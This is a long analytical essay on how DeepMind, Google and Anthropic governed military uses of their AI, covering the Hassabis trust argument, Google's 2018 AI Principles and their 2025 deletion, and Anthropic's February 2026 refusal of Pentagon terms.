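The talks with Google ended in April 2021. The following month, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Hassabis had told staff this on a video call. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The nine-member plan would have given Alphabet a third of the seats.

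Two years later, in April 2023, DeepMind also stopped being a separate company when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, based in California. The new unit, Google DeepMind, says it brought the two together into "a single, focused team" under Hassabis.

The merger gave Hassabis more authority, since he now ran the development of Gemini, Google's most important AI model. But it also meant that the 2014 condition stopped working without Google having to repeal it. The condition covered technology "coming out of DeepMind", a phrase that was clear when DeepMind was a London laboratory with its own staff and code but meant much less once engineers from both laboratories were building one model, which Google put into its products and sold through its cloud business.

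Any limit that a company places on one of its parts is hard to maintain, because the parent can move people and projects across the boundary, often for good commercial reasons unrelated to the limit. The founders had tried to solve this by seeking separate legal status for DeepMind, and without it they depended on Google's goodwill. In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls the sale "a cautionary tale" in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026).

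### Why Hassabis came to prefer trust

Hassabis draws a different lesson from these years. He told Mallaby, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had at first wanted safety to be "trustless", so that it wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions, but later put his energy into "creating real trust".

*Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes Hassabis doubting that a board would act well "when it came to the crunch". The SpaceX meeting gave him some reason for that doubt, and what happened at OpenAI gives more. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Whether or not they were right to dismiss him, their formal power wasn't enough to make the decision hold against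 people who could take the company's value elsewhere.

Hassabis argues that people who set limits years in advance will set them in the wrong place. The 2014 condition is a fair example. The people who wrote it were thinking about the successors of a program that played video games, and nobody was yet selling chatbots that could write code or summarise a thousand documents. Read literally, the condition would have stopped an intelligence agency from using a DeepMind model to find security holes in its own software, while allowing a police force to use one to follow protesters. Kaplow's case for rules doesn't support the condition, because military uses of a new technology are neither common nor alike.

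Somebody has to judge each case as it arises, and Hassabis says he wants a seat "at the table" to help decide safety issues when they come up. A leader gets such a seat by being useful and reasonable over many years. An executive who has delivered what the company needs can object to a contract and be taken seriously, whereas colleagues may see an outside board as an obstacle to get round.

This is culture-based governance, but in the version Kreps described, a firm earns the trust of its customers. Hassabis means trust between himself and the people who run Google. That trust may be real, but the public has no part in it, and citizens can't learn from Pichai's respect for Hassabis whether Google's models help to choose targets.

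The argument also depends on the assumption that the trusted person will object to important decisions and win often enough to affect outcomes, and the critics focus on this assumption.

### The replies of Turner and Kirsch

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner concedes that a board might well fail under pressure, but he says an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure, with no transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares in the company and have friends among the colleagues they would have to oppose. They also think of themselves as part of the company, and may find it painful to admit that it is doing something wrong. Independent directors can have some of these ties too, but usually fewer.

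Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance" (2026). Turner published his account after leaving, but Kirsch still worked there when he published his, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as the complaint of someone who lost an internal dispute.

I think their point about transparency is the stronger one for a reader outside the company, even if a board is as likely to give in as an executive.

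It is easier to find out later that a board gave in than that an executive did, because a board usually leaves minutes, a vote and perhaps a resignation. If an executive gives in during a private conversation, even the staff may never know there was anything to object to. Turner learned of the Pentagon agreement late one night through a group chat, and says that Google never announced it internally.

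Turner also objects to the second step. He thinks a principle is something people commit to beforehand so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that deciding each case on its merits means having no principle. His argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's about the flood plain. Hassabis could reply that a bad rule also does harm, and both are right about some cases. A ban on all military work is probably too crude to last, but a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets doesn't obviously need revising every year.

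Turner also objects that Hassabis decided trust was better only after he had asked for a semi-independent board and Pichai had refused. Turner suspects that Hassabis was justifying an outcome he had been forced to accept. That may be so, but people often learn from failure, and a convenient belief can still be true. The order of events is a reason to examine Hassabis's argument carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether the argument is correct.

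The strongest objection is about results. Hassabis had his seat when Google dropped its prohibitions in 2025 and when it signed with the Pentagon in 2026. Turner says the 2026 agreement contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns and had weaker terms than OpenAI's. He asks when Hassabis would ever secure a binding term through his seat if he couldn't secure one then.

Turner's own alternative also depended on trust. He proposed a review body whose members Google's chief scientist would appoint, and he hoped Dean would do this. Dean didn't take up the idea, and left the company five months later. Turner admits that his plan relied on one reasonable person at the start, but argues that it needed that person only until the seats were filled. After that, he argues, the company would have had to tell its AI staff whenever it overrode the body. Executives could still have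 signed any agreement they liked.

### What can be said for Hassabis

The best defence of Hassabis is that the public would probably not know about any influence he had in private. If he persuaded Pichai to turn down a contract, or to drop the worst clause from a draft, neither would have much reason to say so. The public sees only the agreements Google signed, not those it might have signed without him. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

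Turner's account gives a small example of how much happens in private. He says he learned that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal. He also keeps the details of his lunch with Dean private. He infers from the outcome that Dean never threatened to resign, which is reasonable but still a guess about a conversation between other people.

The agreement's lack of a binding term is evidence that Hassabis had little influence, but its strength depends on what he could have achieved with influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, say there was an even chance that he had real influence, and that Google would have obtained a binding term 60 percent of the time if he had it and 10 percent of the time if he didn't. The lack of a term then lowers the chance that he had influence from 50 to about 31 percent. But if the Pentagon was refusing such terms to nearly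 everybody, the figures might be 15 and 5 percent. The chance would then fall only to about 47 percent, and the agreement would be very weak evidence against his influence.

The second set of numbers has some merit, since Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" terms. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but answers that Google could then have walked away. That is also a fair test of Hassabis's influence, though a harder one, because he would have had to make Google give up the work altogether and accept the government's displeasure. OpenAI did get terms that Turner considers stronger, which suggests there was at least some room to bargain.

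It's also possible that Project Mario's board of nine would have done no better. Alphabet would have kept three votes and presumably the power to cut the budget. In 2026, the independent members would have faced a government that had just tried to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, shares Hassabis's doubts about advance promises. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that the safety community should stop seeking commitments from companies. But he was talking about AI safety in general, and he wanted expert oversight and faster work on AI governance instead, which differs considerably from relying on one executive's judgement.

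The defence would fit almost any outcome. If a good contract is taken as evidence that Hassabis has influence, and a bad one only as evidence that things might have been worse, outsiders cannot find out whether the seat is worth having. He could make his claim easier to test without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many military proposals Google had refused or changed in a year on ethical grounds. Without such information, the claim rests on his word.

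Hassabis still supports some formal oversight. In July 2026 he called for a new American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz compares the plan to FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposal is consistent with Hassabis's doubts about boards, since a regulator's rules would bind every company, so no single firm would lose business by obeying. It would help less with military contracts, because the government that would set up the watchdog is also the customer.

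Personal trust also doesn't pass to a successor, a weakness that became visible a few weeks later. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory. Employees asked whether Hassabis would keep real influence and whether power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, as Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported. The new posts may give Hassabis more say over Alphabet as a whole, but Kavukcuoglu doesn't inherit the trust that Hassabis spent twelve years building with Google's leaders. A director's seat on the proposed board would have passed to a successor with the same vote.

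## Google's AI Principles and their review process, 2018 to 2025

Thousands of Google employees won written rules on military AI by protesting, whereas DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in private. Google published the rules in June 2018 and built a review process around them. The rules were public and covered the whole company, unlike the 2014 condition on DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google deleted the part on weapons and surveillance.

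### Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in April 2017, uses AI to analyse drone video. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract, supplying software that picked out objects and people in the footage. Many employees learned of this only when word spread inside the company in late February 2018. The technology site Gizmodo made it public in March.

A letter to Pichai soon circulated among staff. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (The Washington Times, 2018). The signatories asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April, and more than 4,000 by the start of June.

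Google at first defended the work. A spokesperson said the software flagged images for humans to review and was meant to save lives. The company argued that it was providing only open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, held debates with speakers on both sides. Fortune (2018) reported that she told employees in April that Google was drafting ethical principles. A month later, Gizmodo (2018) reported that the document still hadn't appeared and that about a dozen people were resigning. One employee complained that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

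Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". She gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018).

Google published its principles six days later. The protest had already led Google to give up Maven, though people often credit the principles. Maven was also fairly cheap to give up. Press reports at the time valued the initial contract at between $9 million and $15 million, although some Google executives expected the work to grow substantially.

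### What the principles prohibited

The 2018 text set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Below them, Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google could accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury
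- surveillance tools that collect or use information in breach of "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of human rights and international law

The scope of the ban depends largely on the words "principal purpose". A guided missile is clearly for injuring people, and a database clearly isn't, even if an army keeps a list of targets in it. Maven falls somewhere between them. Software that labels vehicles in a video hurts nobody most of the time, but officers can use the labels to decide what to bomb. An opponent of Maven could argue that it directly facilitates injury, while a supporter could answer that its principal purpose is to save analysts time and that a person still decides whether to bomb. The words "or implementation" might have extended the ban to a general tool that a customer had set up for a violent purpose, but Google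 doesn't seem to have published an interpretation of them.

The ban was therefore much narrower than the one the employees had asked for. Google also named military work it intended to continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

The ban on surveillance was vaguer still. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) acknowledged that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and described a trial framework for deciding. Reviewers would consider how the customer would use a technology, then who the customer was, then possible safeguards such as compulsory face blurring. Acceptable surveillance had to be legal, necessary and proportionate. Google illustrated the framework with an easy case, a dataset that maps forests, crops and other land cover from satellite images.

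In Kaplow's terms, both bans were standards rather than rules, because Google employees had to work out what they meant in each case.

### How the review worked

A central Responsible Innovation team ran the process day to day. It began with about six full-time staff and drew on ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could ask for a review, and the team also checked the company's planned research, products and customer deals for risks.

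Reviewers then weighed the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists and looked up earlier decisions. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares this use of precedent to case law. Reviewers could approve a project, ask for changes or decide against it. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives. The council could stop a project or set a policy for the whole company.

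Google Cloud had its own reviews, partly because its customers often build their own products with the AI it sells them, a member of the Cloud team told Synced (2020). Google may not know at the time of sale what a customer will build, which makes a test based on purpose harder to apply. By 2021, a committee of four senior executives reviewed Cloud's customer deals, and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) states that all four had to agree.

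Requiring all four executives to approve a deal is strict on paper. If each independently approved 80 percent of risky deals, only 41 percent would get through (0.8⁴). In practice, colleagues influence one another, and the committee could pass a difficult deal up to more senior executives. The committee considered only custom AI work, so customers who wanted Google's standard products didn't need its approval.

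The review process stopped some projects. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and said it had held back a general facial recognition service that any software developer could have used. In 2019 it decided not to release the code for a system that could imitate voices. The Cloud committee rejected many proposals for custom systems to assess creditworthiness, and Google then paused all such work because the systems might discriminate. These decisions presumably cost Google some sales, so the process was more than the show Meyer and Rowan might have suspected. More often, reviewers asked for changes. In 2022 they approved most projects for launch on the condition that the team followed their suggestions.

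Very little is known about how the process handled military work. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) illustrates the process with synthetic speech, a library of AI models, and gender bias in translation. Later reports add cases such as facial recognition on a home device and a skin-tone scale. None of these cases involved a defence customer. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) counts more than 500 reviews that year and names government-related work as an area of particular focus, but gives no examples. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often reviewers applied the ban on weapons, or whether they ever refused a sale because of it.

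Everyone with a vote worked for Google. The executive council made the final decisions within the process, and its members ultimately answered to Pichai. Management could also change the process without approval from anyone outside the company. In 2022 Google moved the central team into its compliance office, and in 2023 it began spreading the reviews across its general system for managing business risks. Google may have had good administrative reasons for both changes.

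### The JEDI withdrawal

The best evidence that the principles affected military sales is Google's October 2018 announcement that it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. The Pentagon planned to pay one company up to $10 billion over ten years to run much of its cloud computing. Greene's division had been pursuing the contract during the Maven protests.

Google gave two reasons for not bidding, Bloomberg reported at the time. It couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The second reason alone might have been enough. Most observers also expected Amazon to win, so Google gave up only a small chance of winning the $10 billion contract. Google added that it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, which suggests that it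 objected to some of the work rather than to working for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract for several suppliers, which Google did bid for. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of work. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, told staff that Google would serve the military where the work met the AI Principles. No assessment of the contract by Google's reviewers has become public. Much of the work was ordinary cloud computing, so the Cloud committee for custom AI may never have considered it.

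### The external advisory council

In March 2019 Google made its one attempt to bring in outsiders, announcing an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, wanted them to "question our assumptions", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. The council would have had no power to stop a contract. VentureBeat (2019) reported that its members were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their findings.

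The council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Others disliked the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

Whatever the merits of the objections to James, staff pressure had produced Google's AI Principles and, within a year, helped end the company's only plan for a standing group of outsiders to look at how it applied them. Google never set up a similar group.

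### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google has said Nimbus is for ordinary work by government ministries, not sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. But the customers include the defence ministry, and training documents that The Intercept published in 2022 described tools, largely standard products, for detecting faces and tracking objects in video.

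More is known about the internal advice on Nimbus than on any other contract of this kind, because documents leaked. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers and policy staff had warned, months before the company signed, that its services might be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google had also consulted BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights. BSR recommended that the contract withhold Google's AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, but according to the Times, it did not.

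Google did follow BSR's advice on another product, a tool for recognising celebrities in films and television. It hired BSR to assess the risks, and the product team adopted the recommendations. Google offered the tool only to customers it had vetted and let celebrities opt out. Google was designing this product itself and could add whatever safeguards it wanted, whereas the Israeli government had set terms for Nimbus that all bidders had to accept. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the contract prevented the companies from denying service to particular government bodies.

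In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices to protest against Nimbus, and the company fired 28 of them. That week, Pichai wrote to staff that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", MediaPost reported. During the Maven dispute, Google had called employees who were "actively engaged" in its work an important part of its culture.

### The change of 4 February 2025

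Google announced its new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the senior vice president who oversaw research and the effects of technology on society. They wrote that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and international bodies had meanwhile published their own standards. They also cited global competition over AI, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

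In a blog post, Google said it was updating its principles to focus on three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It didn't mention that it had removed the list of applications it would not pursue. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established the removal from screenshots of the old page. When the reporters asked Google about the removal, a spokesperson sent them the blog post.

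Google's *AI Principles*, the replacement text, has no list of prohibited uses. It commits the company to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The 2018 principles had a very similar test, but a project that passed it could still be prohibited as a weapon. The new text also makes a weaker commitment to international law. In 2018 Google said it would not build technologies whose purpose violated international law. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law, social responsibility and "user goals".

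Hassabis and Manyika's argument about general-purpose technology justified rewriting the weapons ban, but not deleting it. A test of principal purpose suits software written to analyse drone video, but a model that can write essays and plan air strikes has no principal purpose. Google could have promised not to build custom weapons, or not to let customers use its models to choose human targets. The argument applies even less to the surveillance ban, which covered any technology that gathered information in breach of international norms. Hassabis and Manyika also gave no example of a worthwhile project that the old list had prevented.

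Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) called the decision shameful and a dangerous precedent. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that it came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Google wanted to please the new administration. Google was also following its competitors, since OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use a year earlier.

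### One contract under both texts

Suppose an allied country's defence ministry asks Google to build a system that watches drone video and ranks vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying enemy fighters. Officers would use the ranking to decide which vehicles to strike.

Under the 2018 text, reviewers would have had to decide whether the system directly facilitates injury. It probably does, because the ministry wants the ranking mainly to help it choose targets. The ministry could reply that better information prevents mistaken strikes and that an officer makes every decision. But Google would probably have refused. This is custom work, so all four executives on the Cloud committee would have had to accept that reply, and any of them could have cited the ban on weapons.

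Google could approve the contract under a plain reading of the 2025 text. Reviewers would not have to decide whether the system is a weapon. They would ask whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and they could count an ally's security and fewer mistaken strikes as benefits. The officers would provide human oversight. A reviewer who objected to the project would have to argue that the risks were too great while knowing little about how the ministry would use the system.

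Now suppose the ministry buys access to Gemini and writes the ranking instructions itself. Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, and the Cloud committee might never see the deal because Gemini is a standard product. The 2018 principles required reviewers to consider a technology's likely use, so an alert reviewer could still have objected. But the sale might well have gone ahead under either version of the principles. The deletion therefore mattered most for custom military systems and less for general models, which are the main thing AI labs now sell, although critics lost a sentence they could quote.

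### Why the rules were easy to remove

The rules had force in 2018 largely because the engineers who had demanded them had leverage. Google needed them, they could easily find other jobs, and the company had encouraged them to argue with management on internal mailing lists. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this leverage had never been very direct; it worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

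Employees later became less able to pressure Google over military work. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from the episode and shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining power (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Google also had more to gain from military work. Maven was a small contract in a business that Google was only starting to enter, but by 2025 the Pentagon was about to spend heavily on general AI models and Google's rivals were willing to sell them.

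The review process couldn't make up for the loss of staff pressure, because reviewers could tell a product team that its project broke the rules but couldn't stop the company's leaders from changing them. By 2023 Google's published list of principles carried a note that they "may evolve". No customer or outside body had a right to enforce the principles, and Google could delete them without consulting anyone or giving notice.

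Publicity didn't protect the rules either. Journalists reported the deletion within hours and human rights groups condemned it, but Google did not reverse it. The company accepted one of the Pentagon's prototype agreements in July 2025, and in late April 2026, as Beatrice Nolan reported, it agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks. Google has still turned down some military work since the deletion, including a drone swarm project it withdrew from, but it no longer has a published ban that requires it to refuse such work.

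## Anthropic's two limits on military use

Google could delete its ban on weapons without asking anyone, because no customer had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote its limits into terms that its military partners accepted, so the Pentagon had to ask the company to remove them. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but, on 26 February 2026, refused to drop the last two. Two legal scholars credit the company's unusual structure for the refusal, but the public evidence points more towards its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

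### How Anthropic wrote its military terms

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company sought government work early. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company began building partnerships and seeking official approvals for this work in 2023, the year it released Claude. In 2024 it became the first frontier lab to help the Department of Energy evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The partnership with Palantir followed in November 2024, and Claude Gov and the Pentagon agreement came in 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior defence, intelligence and energy officials to help it find national security uses for its models.

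Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would have ruled out much of this work, since it forbids designing weapons and watching people without their consent, among other things. In 2024 Anthropic therefore announced contractual exceptions for selected agencies, which allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis such as identifying sabotage campaigns. It also adapted its model, so Claude Gov refuses fewer requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

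Anthropic's public page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* explains how the company decides which agencies to exempt. The company considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has, and whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule. It depends on "Anthropic's judgment", and the page doesn't name anyone who exercises it.

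The page also describes much narrower exceptions than the military had. The table compares the page's December 2025 version with the ordinary policy and the January 2026 military terms, which became public through Anthropic's lawsuit.

| Use | Ordinary policy | Public exceptions page | Military terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Prohibited | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
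| Cyber operations | Exploiting vulnerabilities prohibited | "Malicious" operations prohibited | Offensive operations allowed |
| Surveillance | Prohibited without consent | Domestic surveillance prohibited | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited |
| Weapons | Design prohibited | Design and use prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited |

The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception and states that all other restrictions remain, so few readers would have guessed that the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, though Anthropic could argue that lawful military hacking isn't "malicious". The surveillance terms also differ, since tracking one American is domestic surveillance but probably not mass surveillance.

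The page limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in the company's safety policy, although Anthropic had applied the stricter Level 3 safeguards to some models since May 2025. Anthropic may not have updated the page, but anyone who relied on it would have misjudged what the company allowed.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. It covers only the mainline models that Anthropic offers to the general public, and Anthropic notes in it that some specialised models don't fully fit. Claude Gov appears to be one of these, so readers can't use the constitution to determine what Claude Gov would refuse to do for an army.

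### Why Anthropic kept these two

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

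This limit is therefore meant to be temporary, but Anthropic hasn't published criteria for ending it. It also told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. That is a good reason not to promise that Claude would work, but it means Anthropic was relying on its general knowledge of how its models fail. The Pentagon could reply that it tests every model itself, but Anthropic would then have to trust those tests in a use where a mistake could kill people.

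The limit on surveillance is more a matter of principle. Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He gave the example of bulk data that agencies can buy without a warrant. If he is right, a promise to obey the law doesn't help much, because the law itself is inadequate.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also had a practical worry about surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove this worry, but it would also be better at building profiles, which would make the objection in principle more pressing.

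### Missiles and Venezuela

Anthropic and the Pentagon still disagree about what Anthropic said at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and asked whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop them because of its limit on autonomous weapons.

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who recall Amodei answering that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during a missile attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. The district court found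 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei first suggested a phone call for unforeseen emergencies and Anthropic later wrote missile defence into its drafts. Nobody has published a transcript. The exchange illustrates a difficulty with firm rules, because someone must still decide what happens when one produces an absurd result. A written exception covers only the emergencies that people have thought of, and phoning a supplier is impractical when operating an air defence system.

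Relations worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in early January 2026. Anthropic's partner Palantir had used Claude in the operation, according to Albergotti's sources. Someone at Anthropic then asked Palantir about it, and a senior Palantir executive, alarmed by what seemed to be disapproval, told the Pentagon about the question.

Michael said on a podcast that he feared the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such raid and leave people at risk, and he took this worry to Hegseth (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the inquiry routine and denied having expressed any concern.

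Michael attributed the remark to an unnamed Anthropic executive, and it is unclear from court records whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the legality of the operation or something else. But Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

Anthropic's account is at least plausible. The company couldn't see what the military did with Claude, so asking a partner was one of the few ways to find out. Michael's fear also had some basis. Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model, but the model might still refuse a request on its own. The Pentagon could have reduced that risk by testing Claude on similar requests beforehand. Reassuring officials would have been harder, because they now suspected that their only supplier of a frontier model for classified work might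 disapprove of that work.

### The refusal of 26 February

In January, Amodei explained the two limits to Michael in detail, presenting them as a judgement about Claude rather than about how the military should fight. He also published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed guardrails "just not workable". Michael also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which made it harder to resolve the dispute by exempting missile defence. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's draft seemed to remove his limits completely. According to the same article, Michael held stock in xAI, a rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

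On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

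The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before Anthropic's refusal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language made "virtually no progress" because the apparent compromise came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it wanted.

*Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that, near the end of negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious because the phrase covered exactly the use he feared most. This is one negotiator's account, and the timing of the offer is unclear. If accurate, it suggests that surveillance was at least as large an obstacle as weapons, though officials talked more about the battlefield.

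The negotiators also discussed keeping Claude in the cloud instead of installing it in weapons. The Decoder, drawing on The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic rejected this proposal, which would not have stopped Claude's output from reaching a weapon.

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand, but acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help it switch. Hegseth announced the designation the next day.

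### Who made the decision

Amodei appears to have made the decision. He wrote the emails, led the delegation to Hegseth and issued the statement. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people at or close to the company were urging him to revive the talks, which suggests they thought the choice was his. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his position had support among staff, so he might have lost some of them if he had given in.

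No board vote on the refusal has become public. The directors may well have discussed it in private, since a chief executive would ordinarily consult them before risking so much revenue. They could have overruled Amodei or dismissed him, and apparently did neither. That could reflect firm support, reluctant acceptance or deference.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This structure gave the directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of a contract, but didn't require them to refuse one. They could have argued, as other labs do, that a careful company does more good by staying involved.

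The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the less common part of Anthropic's structure. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. It does this mainly by electing directors, and no published document gives it a vote on individual contracts. Its appointees, who included the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, did not become a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, nearly seven weeks after the February refusal.

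The Trust's majority was also fragile. By October, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trust had elected three of the remaining directors. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela, and a director elected by investors. If the two groups disagreed, Amodei would break the tie. The Trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know exactly how shareholders could change or dissolve it.

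### Structure or founders

The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg make the best argument for the structure in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which is also a public benefit corporation under nonprofit control. OpenAI's parent foundation can spend the company's profits on health programmes and other charitable work, so OpenAI can present a military contract as a way to fund that work. Anthropic's Trust exists to govern rather than to collect profits, so the company has to justify a contract by its effect on safe AI. Eldar and Ørberg think this made it harder for Anthropic to compromise.

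Their comparison shows that the public benefit form alone can't explain the refusal, because OpenAI has it too. But they don't cite anything the Trust or the board did. The two companies also differ in many ways besides their structure, including who runs them.

The bigger problem is that the same structure had allowed nearly everything else. Under it, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, permitted offensive cyber operations and agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions. If Amodei had signed on 26 February, Eldar and Ørberg's theory could probably have explained that too. Anthropic would have said that its presence made military AI safer, and the directors would have had wide discretion to agree.

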